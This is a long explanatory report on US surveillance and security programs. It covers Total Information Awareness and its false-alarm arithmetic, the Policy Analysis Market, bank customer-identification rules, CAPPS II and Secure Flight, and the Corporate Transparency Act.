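About one flagged person in 3,000 would be a real target. If an investigator needed one working day to clear each false alarm, clearing them all would take about 12,000 investigators a full year. A test that was 99.9 percent accurate would still produce 300,000 false alarms. For false alarms not to outnumber true ones, the test could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 300,000.

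DARPA replied that it did not intend to score everyone. Commercial data mining sorts all customers into classes, whereas an intelligence analyst follows "a narrow trail" from a report of suspicious activity. The office's largest data-search project, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, worked this way. DARPA gave the example of an al-Qaeda planning meeting in Malaysia before the 2001 attacks. The CIA did not put the participants on immigration watch lists until August 2001, after they had entered the United States, and DARPA thought that linking software could have shown the meeting's importance sooner.

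Starting with known suspects changes the arithmetic a great deal. If analysts find 10,000 people connected to those suspects, and 200 of them are real targets, the same 99 percent test gives 198 true alarms and 98 false ones.

But the reply covers only part of DARPA's plan. The agency wrote that a known suspect makes the search much easier, but that terrorists were likely to adapt by using "sleeper" cells with no links to anyone already known. It therefore also wanted software that could find people from patterns of activity alone, which brings back the problem of 300 million people.

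DARPA's other answer was that several later stages of analysis would weed out false leads. If each stage were a fresh test with 99 percent accuracy, and its errors had nothing to do with the errors of the stage before, the numbers would fall quickly:

| Tests in a row | True alarms left | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 2,999,990 |
| 2 | 980 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 970 | 300 |

Real errors are rarely so independent. A chemistry student who takes flying lessons may look suspicious at every stage for the same innocent reasons. DARPA evidently expected this, since it deliberately added innocent but suspicious-looking behaviour to its imaginary world.

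In May 2003 the agency had only begun to test for false alarms and had no results. It wrote that if the software could not pick out terrorists even from simulated data, "there is no reason to proceed". The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003), written that March, had listed technical feasibility among the questions Congress might examine. Congress ended the project before anyone could answer that question.

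### How the project lost its money

The office was never secret. The New York Times reported Poindexter's appointment in February 2002 (Markoff, 2002, *Chief Takes Over New Agency to Thwart Attacks on U.S.*), and his August speech was public. Little happened until November, when the newspaper described the project in more detail and its columnist William Safire published "You Are a Suspect", which the anti-tax group Citizens for Limited Taxation reposted. Safire warned that if Poindexter got the power he wanted, the government would "in the next few weeks" combine commercial records with passport applications, divorce records and bridge tolls to build a file on every citizen.

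Safire was wrong about the timing. That same month, Popp said the project was at least three years from completion and that DARPA would not operate the finished system, according to Government Executive's *Tech Insider* (2002). But Safire was right about who was in charge. Poindexter had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him in 1990 of lying to Congress and other charges, and an appeals court overturned the convictions the next year. This history left him poorly placed to assure Congress that the government would not misuse private records.

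The office's name and logo made things worse. Popp drew the logo himself, he told Government Executive's *The Logo That Took Down DARPA's Information Awareness Office* (2015). He turned the A in IAO into the pyramid from the dollar bill, the I into the eye above it and the O into a globe. Poindexter added a Latin motto meaning "knowledge is power". Popp had meant the design for DARPA's own scientists, and later thought the office could have used a more "benign logo".

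In December 2002 DARPA took the logo off its website. By the end of the month it had also substituted a vaguer chart for one that listed the types of data TIA might use. The journalist Declan McCullagh posted before-and-after images in *Poindexter's incredibly shrinking .mil site* (2002), so the removals also became news.

Senator Ron Wyden introduced an amendment to restrict Total Information Awareness in January 2003, and the Senate adopted it by voice vote on the 23rd. The version the Senate took up would have stopped research money 60 days after enactment unless the administration submitted a report on the project. House and Senate negotiators extended the deadline to 90 days and kept a ban on using the system against US citizens without specific approval from Congress, even though the Pentagon had just announced two oversight boards. Wyden's account in Roll Call, *Surveillance Program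 Tramples Rights* (2003), lists Patrick Leahy, who had fought Clipper, as a co-sponsor. Republicans Ted Stevens and Charles Grassley supported the amendment, as did Daniel Inouye, a Democrat from Hawaii.

DARPA delivered its report on 20 May, a day before the deadline. The report renamed the project from "Total Information Awareness" to "Terrorism Information Awareness" because the old name had given some people the impression that the system would build dossiers on citizens. The tools stayed the same. The ACLU's Barry Steinhardt called the renaming Orwellian in the ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003).

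In July the Senate voted to eliminate the project's funding. The administration objected that this would deny the country "an important potential tool in the war on terrorism". Later that month the public learned that the same office was funding a betting market on political violence in the Middle East. Wyden said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) that the discovery gave him another reason to keep pressing. Poindexter left in August.

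Congress finished the 2004 defence spending act on 25 September, and it became law five days later. Section 8131 prohibited spending from "this or any other Act" on the Terrorism Information Awareness Program. The ban covered "any successor program" in any federal agency and the individual components that DARPA had developed. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (Congressional Record, 2003) also ordered the Pentagon to close the office immediately, and Wyden said "the lights are out." The report let DARPA keep only four of the office's projects: one to detect biological attacks, two on war games and one on translating and transcribing foreign languages.

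The Department of Defense Inspector General finished an audit that December, after the funding had stopped. The audit, *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), reported no privacy violations, but it found that senior officials had not specifically addressed privacy until Congress and the public complained, and that none of the three main development contracts required any work on it. DARPA had considered privacy in real use the responsibility of whichever agency adopted the system. Its director protested that DARPA was not building a system for domestic police, but a senior Pentagon official had told the press that law enforcement would also get TIA if it proved useful.

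### Basketball and Topsail

The ban in Section 8131 did not apply to "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which a classified annex to the act described. Agencies could deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

Anyone who read the act could therefore see that some work would continue, but not which work. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed this out within days. It also drew attention to a similar data-mining program, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an NSA-based research body for the intelligence agencies. That program had received little notice, partly because it had no one as controversial as Poindexter leading it. Inouye, who had supported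 Wyden's amendment, defended the classified work as very important to fighting terrorism overseas.

In February 2006 National Journal (2006), a Washington magazine, reported where two of the main TIA components had gone. One was the prototype that tied the other tools together, and the other was Genoa II, software to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks. Both had moved to ARDA under new names. The magazine relied partly on documents and partly on people who would not let it name them, and the evidence is stronger for some points than for others:

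| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| A new sponsor took over the prototype work, and the contractor renamed it "Basketball" | E-mail from an executive at the contractor, Hicks & Associates |
| Basketball had full funding until at least September 2004 | Public Defense Department document |
| The new sponsor was ARDA | Unnamed sources; the same public document puts the testing at a centre that ARDA ran jointly with SAIC, the owner of Hicks |
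| Genoa II became "Topsail" | Unnamed sources; Topsail's public description nearly repeats Genoa II's |
| SAIC won a $3.7 million contract for Topsail in October 2005 | Government press release |
| The NSA used TIA tools to eavesdrop on people in the United States | Neither |

The evidence that TIA continued as Basketball is strong. The Defense Department document called Basketball a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would warn officials early and help them decide what to do. In 2003 the department's Inspector General had listed a TIA contract under a nearly identical title. That independent government record supports the magazine's account. Another employee at Hicks reminded the staff by e-mail that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

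National Journal's unnamed sources said that funding for the projects remained intact after the move, often under the same contracts, but the published documents do not establish that for the whole period. Hicks won a $19 million contract to build the prototype in late 2002, while TIA was still at DARPA, and National Journal did not give a figure for Basketball. The Pentagon had planned to spend $50.8 million on Genoa II over three years. The $3.7 million Topsail award is one contract, not the program's total budget, so comparing the two figures does not show how far the work shrank. An Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts said in 2006 that the program was being cancelled for lack of funds.

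The last row of the table mattered most to the public in 2006, because the NSA was being criticized for listening to Americans' calls without warrants. The evidence connecting TIA to that eavesdropping is circumstantial. TIA's documents described its goal as an "early-warning system", the phrase President Bush used for the eavesdropping program. Tom Armour, who had managed Genoa II, had said ARDA wanted technology for analysing large volumes of phone and e-mail traffic. Popp said the NSA had not used TIA tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but that he could not say whether it had done so separately. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny anything.

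### What the ban stopped, and who could still see

The ban stopped much of the program. DARPA lost the office and most of its projects, including Genisys and the software for recognising people by face or gait at a distance. The limits on deployment also blocked the handover to domestic police that Pentagon officials had described. Topsail's fate suggests that classified programs can run short of money too.

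But Congress did not stop the contractors, the software or the underlying idea from moving to another agency. In July 2003 the House had passed a stricter clause on transfers, which appears in Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). It would have barred agencies from transferring a component that was ready to deploy until the defence secretary had described it to Congress in detail and Congress had authorised the transfer by law. The final act has no such clause. The House version exempted deployment for foreign intelligence, so it might not have prevented the move to ARDA, but it might have made someone report it.

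The legality of Basketball and Topsail depends on whether the classified annex covered them, and outsiders cannot read the annex. Inouye's defence of the classified work suggests that the negotiators knew roughly what they were allowing. The ban and the exception are in the same section, so "continued in secret" describes the details of the work better than the decision to allow it.

Oversight changed more than the technology did. While TIA was at DARPA, the public could read a report on how the system would work and budgets for most of its components. The Pentagon's inspector general was auditing the contracts, and a committee of outside experts advised the defence secretary on privacy. After the surviving work moved to an intelligence agency, only members of Congress and staff with access to classified information could follow it, and only if they knew what to ask for. The inspector general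 recommended a formal privacy assessment and an ombudsman before any research of this kind resumed, but the law did not require such assessments for intelligence systems.

National Journal reported that the prototype had included privacy-protection technology, which ARDA might have dropped or scaled back. Inouye had assured the public that the classified programs had all the usual safeguards of foreign intelligence work, but critics had no way to check this.

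Even Wyden appeared not to know whether the programs had continued. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in February 2006, he asked whether "Mr. Poindexter's programs are going on somewhere else". John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy, who had run the NSA until the year before, said he would like to answer in closed session.

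## The Policy Analysis Market: cancelled in a day

The Policy Analysis Market (PAM) was a planned Pentagon website where people would buy and sell contracts on political, economic and military conditions in the Middle East, and officials would read the prices as forecasts. Two senators denounced it on 28 July 2003, and the deputy defence secretary announced its end the next morning. Congress took ten months to shut down Total Information Awareness, a larger project in the same office.

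PAM would not have monitored anyone. Traders would have joined by choice, and a bank would have kept their names from the government. It belongs among these cases because it was a security program meant to give officials something that private people had and the state lacked, in this case their knowledge and opinions. If programs died mainly because they invaded privacy, PAM should have been one of the safest projects in John Poindexter's office.

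### How the prices would have worked

The simplest contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event has a 40 percent chance will buy below 40 cents and sell above it. When buying and selling balance at 40 cents, that price roughly summarises the traders' beliefs. PAM's website, quoted in Cisler (2003), compared this to how analysts already watched oil futures for signs of trouble in the Middle East.

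The market would have covered Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. *The Policy Analysis Market*, a paper by Polk, Hanson and colleagues for a June 2003 conference, described five contracts for each country, on its economic health, its civil stability, its military disposition, and its economic and military involvement with the United States. Another five contracts were global, including ones on deaths from terrorism and US military deaths. Traders could also nominate yes-or-no questions about near-term events for the operators to approve or reject. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, would judge the results. According to Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who invented the market's trading method, the firm charged so much that the designers gave up their plan to cover the whole world.

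The designers' main innovation was to let people trade on combinations of events. They wanted to know, for example, how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect political stability there. Suppose the market showed these prices (the numbers are invented):

- "US troops leave Saudi Arabia this year": 40 cents
- "Serious unrest in Saudi Arabia this year": 16 cents
- "Both": 10 cents

The implied chance of unrest if the troops leave is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. If they stay, it is (16 − 10) ÷ (100 − 40), or 10 percent. Suppose a Saudi expert has no idea whether the troops will leave but thinks the chance of unrest is 50 percent if they do. She buys one "both" contract and pays for it by selling a quarter of a "troops leave" contract for the same 10 cents.

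| What happens | She receives | She owes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Troops leave, unrest | $1.00 | 25 cents | +75 cents |
| Troops leave, no unrest | 0 | 25 cents | −25 cents |

She has bet only on the subject she knows. If she is right, she gains 25 cents on average whenever the troops leave. Her buying raises the price of "both", and at 20 cents the market's forecast would match hers. These prices would not show that a withdrawal *causes* unrest, since Washington might withdraw because it expected unrest.

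Eight yes-or-no questions can turn out in 256 ways, which need 255 prices (the last one follows, because they must add up to $1), so few people would trade any one combination. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tested an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price and adjusts it after each trade, so nobody has to wait for a trading partner. In the laboratory, six traders using it set 255 prices in five minutes, more accurately than with the two other methods the team tried. The program needed a subsidy because on average it would lose money to well-informed traders. The team had budgeted $50,000 for this, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

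### Money and readiness

DARPA first asked for proposals in May 2001, before the September attacks and before Poindexter's office existed. Net Exchange, a small San Diego company, won the contract for PAM. By July 2003 DARPA had spent about $600,000 on it and planned to spend another $149,000. The $8 million that critics quoted was the administration's request for the next two years of FutureMAP, the wider research program on forecasting markets.

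According to the website, registration would open on Friday, 1 August and trading on 1 October, with a target of 10,000 traders. Hanson describes a smaller plan, which the team adopted because the Senate had already voted to cut the office's money. Under that plan, 100 testers would start on 1 September with $100 each, and the public would join in January. Senator Dorgan's remarks support Hanson's account. He quoted the project's manager, from that Tuesday's Wall Street Journal, on signing up "the first 100".

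Whether PAM would have worked is less clear. In the comments at Econlib (2005), a user of commercial betting sites objected that PAM's website was five plain pages, with no sign of arrangements for settling trades, checking eligibility or preventing money laundering. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software and was well on the way with the rest.

### Monday and Tuesday

Ron Wyden, who was also trying to end Total Information Awareness, had spent about six months looking for examples of government waste with Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota. On Monday they held a press conference and handed out pages from PAM's website. Wyden said they based their statement "on the Web site alone" (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003).

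The pages that caused the anger showed a sample trading screen, whose contracts included the overthrow of the king of Jordan, the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and American recognition of Palestine. Hanson says the president of Net Exchange added the Arafat and North Korea items as colourful examples. The site also told prospective traders that taking part "should prove engaging and may prove profitable". Wyden told reporters that somebody who bought a contract on a prime minister's assassination at 5 cents would collect $1 if the killing happened. Dorgan asked how Americans would react if a foreign government ran such a market on American leaders.

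The Pentagon at first defended the plan as a new way to predict and prevent attacks, according to VOA's *'Terror Futures Market' Reaps Criticism from US Congress* (2003). But DARPA did not yet have a response to the senators' letter when Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD’s Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) appeared that day. Dorgan said the department took the page off the web a couple of hours after the press conference.

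On Tuesday morning the story was on the front page of the New York Times. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, read about PAM in the newspaper on his way to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, according to The Washington Times (2003). He told the committee that he shared its shock and that the program "is being terminated". On the Senate floor the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, demanded an apology to the families of 11 September victims and read out the sample price for the king's overthrow, 23 cents (Congressional Record, *Trading in Death*, 2003). The Republican majority leader, Bill Frist, wrote to two committee chairmen asking them to deny the project funding.

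When Wyden and Dorgan met reporters again after a lunch meeting, they welcomed the cancellation and asked who had thought of the idea. Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003) shows that Wyden was unsure whether the approval requirement in his law of early 2003 covered a website run by a contractor. With the market cancelled, nobody had to answer that question. At 3 p.m. the business channel CNNfn was reporting that the Pentagon had scrapped the market, and Congress had not voted on anything.

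### Were the senators right about it?

Hanson says the senators falsely accused his team of planning bets on individual terrorist attacks. He adds that in the day between the accusation and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked the team whether the charge was true or whether it could drop the offending parts.

He is right about the lack of debate, but the senators had read the published material fairly. DARPA's report to Congress on 20 May had described contracts that would pay $1 "if an attack takes place". The project's website gave an assassination as an example, and the designers' list included deaths from terrorism and US military deaths. The senators were less accurate about how terrorists could exploit the market. Wyden warned that al-Qaeda might raise money by betting on its own attacks, but nobody could have raised much with bets of a few tens of dollars. He also said the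 traders' anonymity would give terrorists "a pretty big wall to hide behind". Traders would have been anonymous to DARPA, but the bank holding their deposits would have known who they were.

Hanson later tried to measure how much the critics knew. He collected 396 media articles about PAM and had independent raters score each on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable. He then compared the scores with six signs that an article was well informed:

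- it mentioned somebody with firsthand knowledge
- it appeared longer after the uproar
- it was longer
- it was news rather than opinion
- the publication was more prestigious
- the publication came out less often, for example monthly instead of daily

All six were associated with a more favourable view. The abstract, reprinted in the blog post *terrorism futures*, predicts that a 2,000-word news article that mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days later would be solidly favourable. Hanson concluded that policy had followed the uninformed side.

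He had helped design the market, however, and he chose the six signs. Using independent raters guards against bias in the scores but not in that choice. Most people with firsthand knowledge of PAM had worked on it, so an article that mentioned one would probably be kinder whether or not its writer understood more. Time is also an ambiguous sign. One reader at Econlib suggested that people need time to "develop a rationale for a bad idea", and after PAM was cancelled, a journalist with a fresh angle was more likely to defend it than to condemn it again. The study shows that the first day's coverage was unusually hostile. It can't show that a better-informed Congress would have kept the project, because a senator could understand the prices perfectly and still object to the government paying for a market in assassinations.

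### Why it fell so fast

Moral revulsion is the obvious explanation, and there is good evidence for it. Members of both parties condemned the plan within a day. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it absurd, and Hillary Clinton called it "a futures market in death". But private betting markets had already taken bets on the toppling of Saddam Hussein, as IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* pointed out, without any comparable outcry, so it was the government's involvement that offended the senators.

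Poindexter's name mattered too, though perhaps less than Wyden's speeches imply. It helps explain why two senators were reading the office's website in July. *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, a release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, presented the cancellation as a step towards closing all of Poindexter's programs. But the market had already received some publicity under the same director. *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market* lists a television interview titled "Trading war futures" and a trade-paper story about looking for "terror clues" in markets, both from March 2003. Neither caused a scandal, but the later reports had the sample screen and two senators willing to publicize it.

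Congress had some warning of the program. It had received DARPA's report two months earlier, and Wyden said he had written to ask for more details, including on this project, and got no reply. Dorgan nevertheless said that neither he nor Wyden had known about the program. DARPA had disclosed the idea in writing but had not prepared any member of Congress to explain it.

PAM probably ended so quickly mainly because it had no sponsor. The team had considered running the markets inside government agencies, but transferring money between agencies raised legal problems and no single agency was keen to take part. No intelligence agency was waiting for the forecasts, so Wolfowitz could end PAM without consulting a user. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, announced the same day that continuing made no sense, citing doubts about whether terrorists could manipulate the prices. The FBI, by contrast, had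 spent years lobbying for the 1994 wiretap law because it wanted to use it.

### Forecasting without the Pentagon

The government later returned to the idea in a form that was harder to attack. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research body, had succeeded the agency that took over the Total Information Awareness prototype. From 2011, it paid university teams to forecast world events. A team at George Mason used Hanson's method for combined bets, with points instead of money.

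Private companies later built the real-money version. In 2003 Dorgan had asked whether the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, would have authority over PAM. In September 2025 the commission approved PredictIt, a political betting site, as a regulated exchange, after a federal court ruled in the site's favour that July, according to references in Wikipedia's *PredictIt*. Early in 2026 Polymarket, another betting company, was taking bets on whether Ali Khamenei would lose power in Iran. Ami Magazine's *The Prediction Market* (2026) reported prices that implied a 21 percent chance by the end of March and 51 percent by the end of December. The contract is close to the one on the king of Jordan that helped to get PAM cancelled. Unlike PAM, companies like Polymarket have owners and customers who lose something if the market closes.

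Forecasts from prediction markets may be worth less than PAM's designers hoped. In 2007, Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that these markets could substantially improve decisions. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* cites their argument, then begins its own examination by remarking that everyone knows the markets are casinos.

Wyden's complaint about insiders has also resurfaced. In 2003 he said that anyone who knew of a coming attack should call the FBI instead of buying contracts. But a forecasting market pays people who know more than others, so it attracts the traders he was worried about. In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket account won roughly $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces captured him. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, responded with a bill to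 stop federal officials from trading on inside information in these markets.

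## Identity checks that were withdrawn, revived or cut back

The government may still get the information it wanted after a program is cancelled. Since 1998, American officials have tried to learn more about who opens a bank account, who boards a plane and who owns a company. Opponents fought all three schemes hard. Congress enacted a smaller version of the bank rule after the attacks of September 2001, and the airline scheme came back in a narrower form. The company-ownership law is still in place, but the Treasury has exempted nearly every company it covered.

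### The 1998 bank proposal

On 7 December 1998 four federal agencies that supervise banks proposed nearly identical "Know Your Customer" rules. Banks already had to report suspicious transactions but had no specific duty to look for them. FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1998) gives the version for about 6,000 state-chartered banks under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. By April 2000 each bank would have needed a written program, approved by its board, for doing five things:

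1. establish each new customer's true identity
2. find out where the customer's money came from
3. work out the customer's normal and expected transactions
4. monitor accounts for transactions that did not fit
5. decide whether to report those transactions to the government

For a customer living on a salary, the bank could have recorded payroll deposits as the source of funds and looked only at transactions above a set limit. Wealthy clients with private bankers would have faced closer scrutiny. Banks would also have had to identify the person behind an account, such as the controlling shareholder of a closely held company.

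The FDIC had considered recommending such programs instead of requiring them, but it expected customers to refuse the questions and take their money elsewhere. It rejected an exemption for small banks because it expected criminals to move to those banks. It estimated the paperwork at about 20 hours per bank, mostly for the one-time work of writing the program. The agency devoted one paragraph to privacy, telling banks to collect only the information they needed and to protect it. It asked the public whether better compliance outweighed "the actual or perceived invasion of personal privacy interests".

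FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999) counted 254,394 comments, of which only 105, about one in 2,400, were in favour. The often-quoted figure of a quarter of a million covers only the FDIC's count. *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999), from the OCC, the Treasury office that supervises national banks, reports more than 16,000 others.

The Libertarian Party ran a website that sent comments by e-mail, so the total reflects organisation as well as public anger, as with the comments on Clipper. BankersOnline's *Process is Everything* adds that many commenters relied on wrong information. But the banks understood the proposal well, and all those that commented opposed it. They expected high costs, especially for small banks, and feared losing customers to financial firms that the rules did not cover. They also needed their staff to prepare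 computers for the year 2000. Both citizens and banks argued that the regulators had no authority to issue the rules.

On 4 March 1999, Singleton told a House subcommittee that the proposed "Know Your Customer" rules contradicted what other parts of the Clinton administration were saying about privacy (*"Know Your Customer" as Incoherent Privacy Policy*, 1999). The next day, the Senate urged the regulators to withdraw the rules. The following Monday, the FDIC's chairwoman, Donna Tanoue, said she would ask her board to drop them (AP, *FDIC Chief Yields On New Rules*). The agencies withdrew the rules by the end of the month.

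Much of the practice continued anyway. The OCC said that the large majority of national banks already had procedures for identifying customers and detecting suspected crime, and banks still had to report suspicious transactions. Public opposition stopped a new legal duty but probably changed less inside the banks than the number of comments suggests.

### What Congress enacted in 2001

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 31 months after the withdrawal. Section 326 ordered the Treasury and the financial regulators to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Customer Identification Programs Mandated by the USA PATRIOT Act*, firms had to verify identity "to the extent reasonable and practicable", keep records of the information they used, and consult government lists of suspected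 terrorists. The rules came out in May 2003.

The attacks made the law possible, but Congress and the regulators had also changed the scheme. The U.S. Treasury had to write matching rules with the bank supervisors and the securities and futures regulators. The draft rule in the Federal Register (2002) let a bank skip the check for a customer whose identity it had already properly verified.

| | 1998 proposal | Section 326 and its rules |
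|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Regulators' reading of a 1990 law on banks' internal procedures | Direct order from Congress |
| Firms covered | Banks and savings associations | Also brokers and other financial firms |
| Existing customers | Banks monitor them, and identify them if in doubt | Exempt if the bank has already verified them |
| Questions | Identity, source of funds, expected transactions | Identity |
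| Government lists | None | Lists of suspected terrorists |

The new version resolved the banks' complaints about legal authority and unfair competition. It also left out the questions about money and habits that had made the old proposal feel like spying. Regulators received roughly 500 comments on the 2002 drafts, most of them from the industry. The only large public dispute was over whether banks could accept identity cards issued by Mexican consulates.

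The omitted parts then returned piece by piece. Another section of the PATRIOT Act made banks ask about the source of funds in large private accounts held by foreigners. In 2016 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that collects banks' reports, told banks to work out the purpose of each customer relationship, build a risk profile and keep monitoring. Banks had to comply from May 2018, and by then federal rules required most of what the public had rejected in 1999. (Officials have since proposed similar identity checks for cloud-computing companies.)

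The checks gained enough votes to pass after the 9/11 attacks, but the attacks were not evidence that the checks would have prevented them. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found that the hijackers had opened American bank accounts in their own names, with real passports, and that their transactions gave banks no good reason to report them. Checking customers against a government watchlist could have helped only if the government had listed the men in time. It listed two of them in August 2001, long after they had begun banking in the United States.

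### What bank checks cost and what they catch

Almost all the published evidence covers the whole system of identity checks, monitoring and reporting. Nobody has a good measure of what identity checks catch on their own.

The costs are easier to find. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 11 banks for a 2020 report. In 2018, each bank spent between about $14,000 and about $21 million on these duties. This was 0.4 to 2.4 percent of operating expenses, and the burden was greatest for small banks. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of the spending, slightly more than any other duty. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and reported that together they spent $2.4 billion in 2017 and employed 14,000 people on the work.

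The best-known figures on results also come from the Institute's survey, whose 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of the reports. If that rate held at every bank, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. Total Information Awareness faced the same problem of rare targets and many false alarms.

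Ronald Pol, a policy researcher in New Zealand, estimated in 2020 that governments recover less than 0.1 percent of criminals' proceeds under the world's anti-money-laundering rules, and that complying with the rules costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

Defenders of the checks have good replies to some of these criticisms. Banks cannot see most uses of their reports, because investigators search FinCEN's database without telling the bank that filed the report. In a GAO survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72 percent said they had used such reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators say that a bank report named a main suspect in about 87 percent of the cases they recommended for prosecution in fiscal 2022 to 2024. Defenders also argue that the checks deter some people from ever trying to open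 an account, which seizures would not show. Pol's percentage depends on a very rough estimate of how much money criminals make in total.

But an investigator who "used" a report may only have glanced at it, and a suspect whose name appears in the database may have come to the agency's attention some other way. There is fairly good evidence that the records help investigators who already have a suspect, and much less that they often reveal new ones. Finding new suspects was the purpose of the monitoring proposed in 1998.

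Weak results have not threatened the system politically. Banks pay for it and spread the cost over all their customers, who mostly notice a request for a passport or driver's licence. Congress does not have to vote on most of the cost every year, as it does for a program with its own budget.

### From CAPPS II to Secure Flight

Airline screening had the same crisis behind it and still failed at first. Since the late 1990s airlines had run a computer system that chose some passengers for extra checks, mainly from details of their bookings. It flagged about half of the hijackers on 11 September 2001, but at that time a flag affected only how the airline handled checked bags. The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) set out to build a stronger replacement, CAPPS II (the second Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System), which would have worked as follows:

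1. A passenger would give the airline a full name, home address, home telephone number and date of birth.
2. Commercial data companies would compare these with their own records and return a score for how likely it was that the identity was genuine.
3. The government would check the passenger against watch lists and other data and assign a level of risk.
4. Depending on the level, the passenger would go through normal screening, face an extra search, or meet the police.

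In August 2003 TSA said it would also look for people wanted for violent crimes. The next month the public learned that JetBlue had given about five million passenger records to an Army contractor for a separate data-mining study. Other airlines became unwilling to hand over records, and TSA could not test the system without them.

Congress did not ban CAPPS II. The homeland security spending law for 2004 allowed testing but barred deployment until GAO reported that TSA had dealt with eight matters:

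- an internal oversight board
- a way for passengers to appeal and correct errors
- databases accurate enough to avoid a large number of false alarms
- stress tests showing that the search tools worked
- safeguards against abuse by staff
- protection against hackers
- policies for overseeing how officials used the system
- no remaining privacy concerns about the design

In his signing statement, President Bush called the condition advisory, arguing that an auditor working for Congress could not hold up the executive branch. GAO reported in February 2004 that TSA had fully dealt with only one of the eight, the oversight board. It also warned that a terrorist could defeat the system with a stolen identity.

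In July 2004 the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, said the program was effectively dead. The September 11 attacks had happened less than three years earlier, so a recent crisis clearly does not guarantee that a program survives. The audit probably mattered more than a general debate about privacy would have, because it gave members of Congress who favoured aviation security a list of practical failures to cite.

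In August TSA announced Secure Flight, which dropped the search for wanted criminals and the general risk score and concentrated on matching passengers' names against government watch lists. Airlines had been doing the matching themselves, with uneven results. Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing that month that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because of a name on a list. In December Congress required TSA by law to take over the matching.

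Secure Flight, the narrower program, nearly failed as well. Congress carried the earlier conditions over to it and added two more. In July 2005 GAO found that a TSA contractor had collected more than 100 million commercial records for tests without properly telling the public, and Congress then prohibited the use of commercial data. TSA suspended the work in early 2006 to rebuild the program. Under its final rule of October 2008, airlines had to request each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex, and TSA promised to delete the records of cleared passengers within seven days. In 2009 GAO judged that TSA had generally met nine of the ten conditions and conditionally met the last. By the end of 2010 TSA was checking passengers against watch lists for all the airlines the rule covered.

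Secure Flight has expanded since then. GAO reported in 2014 that TSA had added more lists and risk-based rules, and was sorting passengers into high, low and unknown risk. CAPPS II would have sorted them in much the same way, though partly using commercial data. Some of the restrictions that helped Secure Flight get started no longer applied.

### Company ownership reports

The Corporate Transparency Act started with firmer legal authority than the 1998 bank rules or CAPPS II. Congress passed it on 1 January 2021 with bipartisan support, as part of a defence bill, overriding a veto by President Trump that was mostly for unrelated reasons. The act targeted shell companies, which have no real business and can hide who controls a bank account or a house. Most small companies had to give FinCEN the name, birth date, address and identity document of anyone who controlled the company or owned at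 least a quarter of it. Reporting began on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*).

The burden fell directly on owners, with no bank or airline to absorb it. West Virginia Record's *McCuskey leads multistate coalition supporting challenge to CTA* (2025) reported that opponents quoted FinCEN's own estimate that compliance would take more than 150 million hours and cost nearly $30 billion over the first two years. That comes to about four and a half hours and $900 per company.

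Small-business groups sued to block the Corporate Transparency Act. A federal judge in Alabama held it unconstitutional in March 2024, and one in Texas blocked it nationwide that December. The Supreme Court paused the Texas order in January 2025. On 2 March 2025 the new administration's Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies. On 26 March FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting them, which made the lawsuits largely irrelevant. Only about 20,000 foreign companies registered in the United States still had to report.

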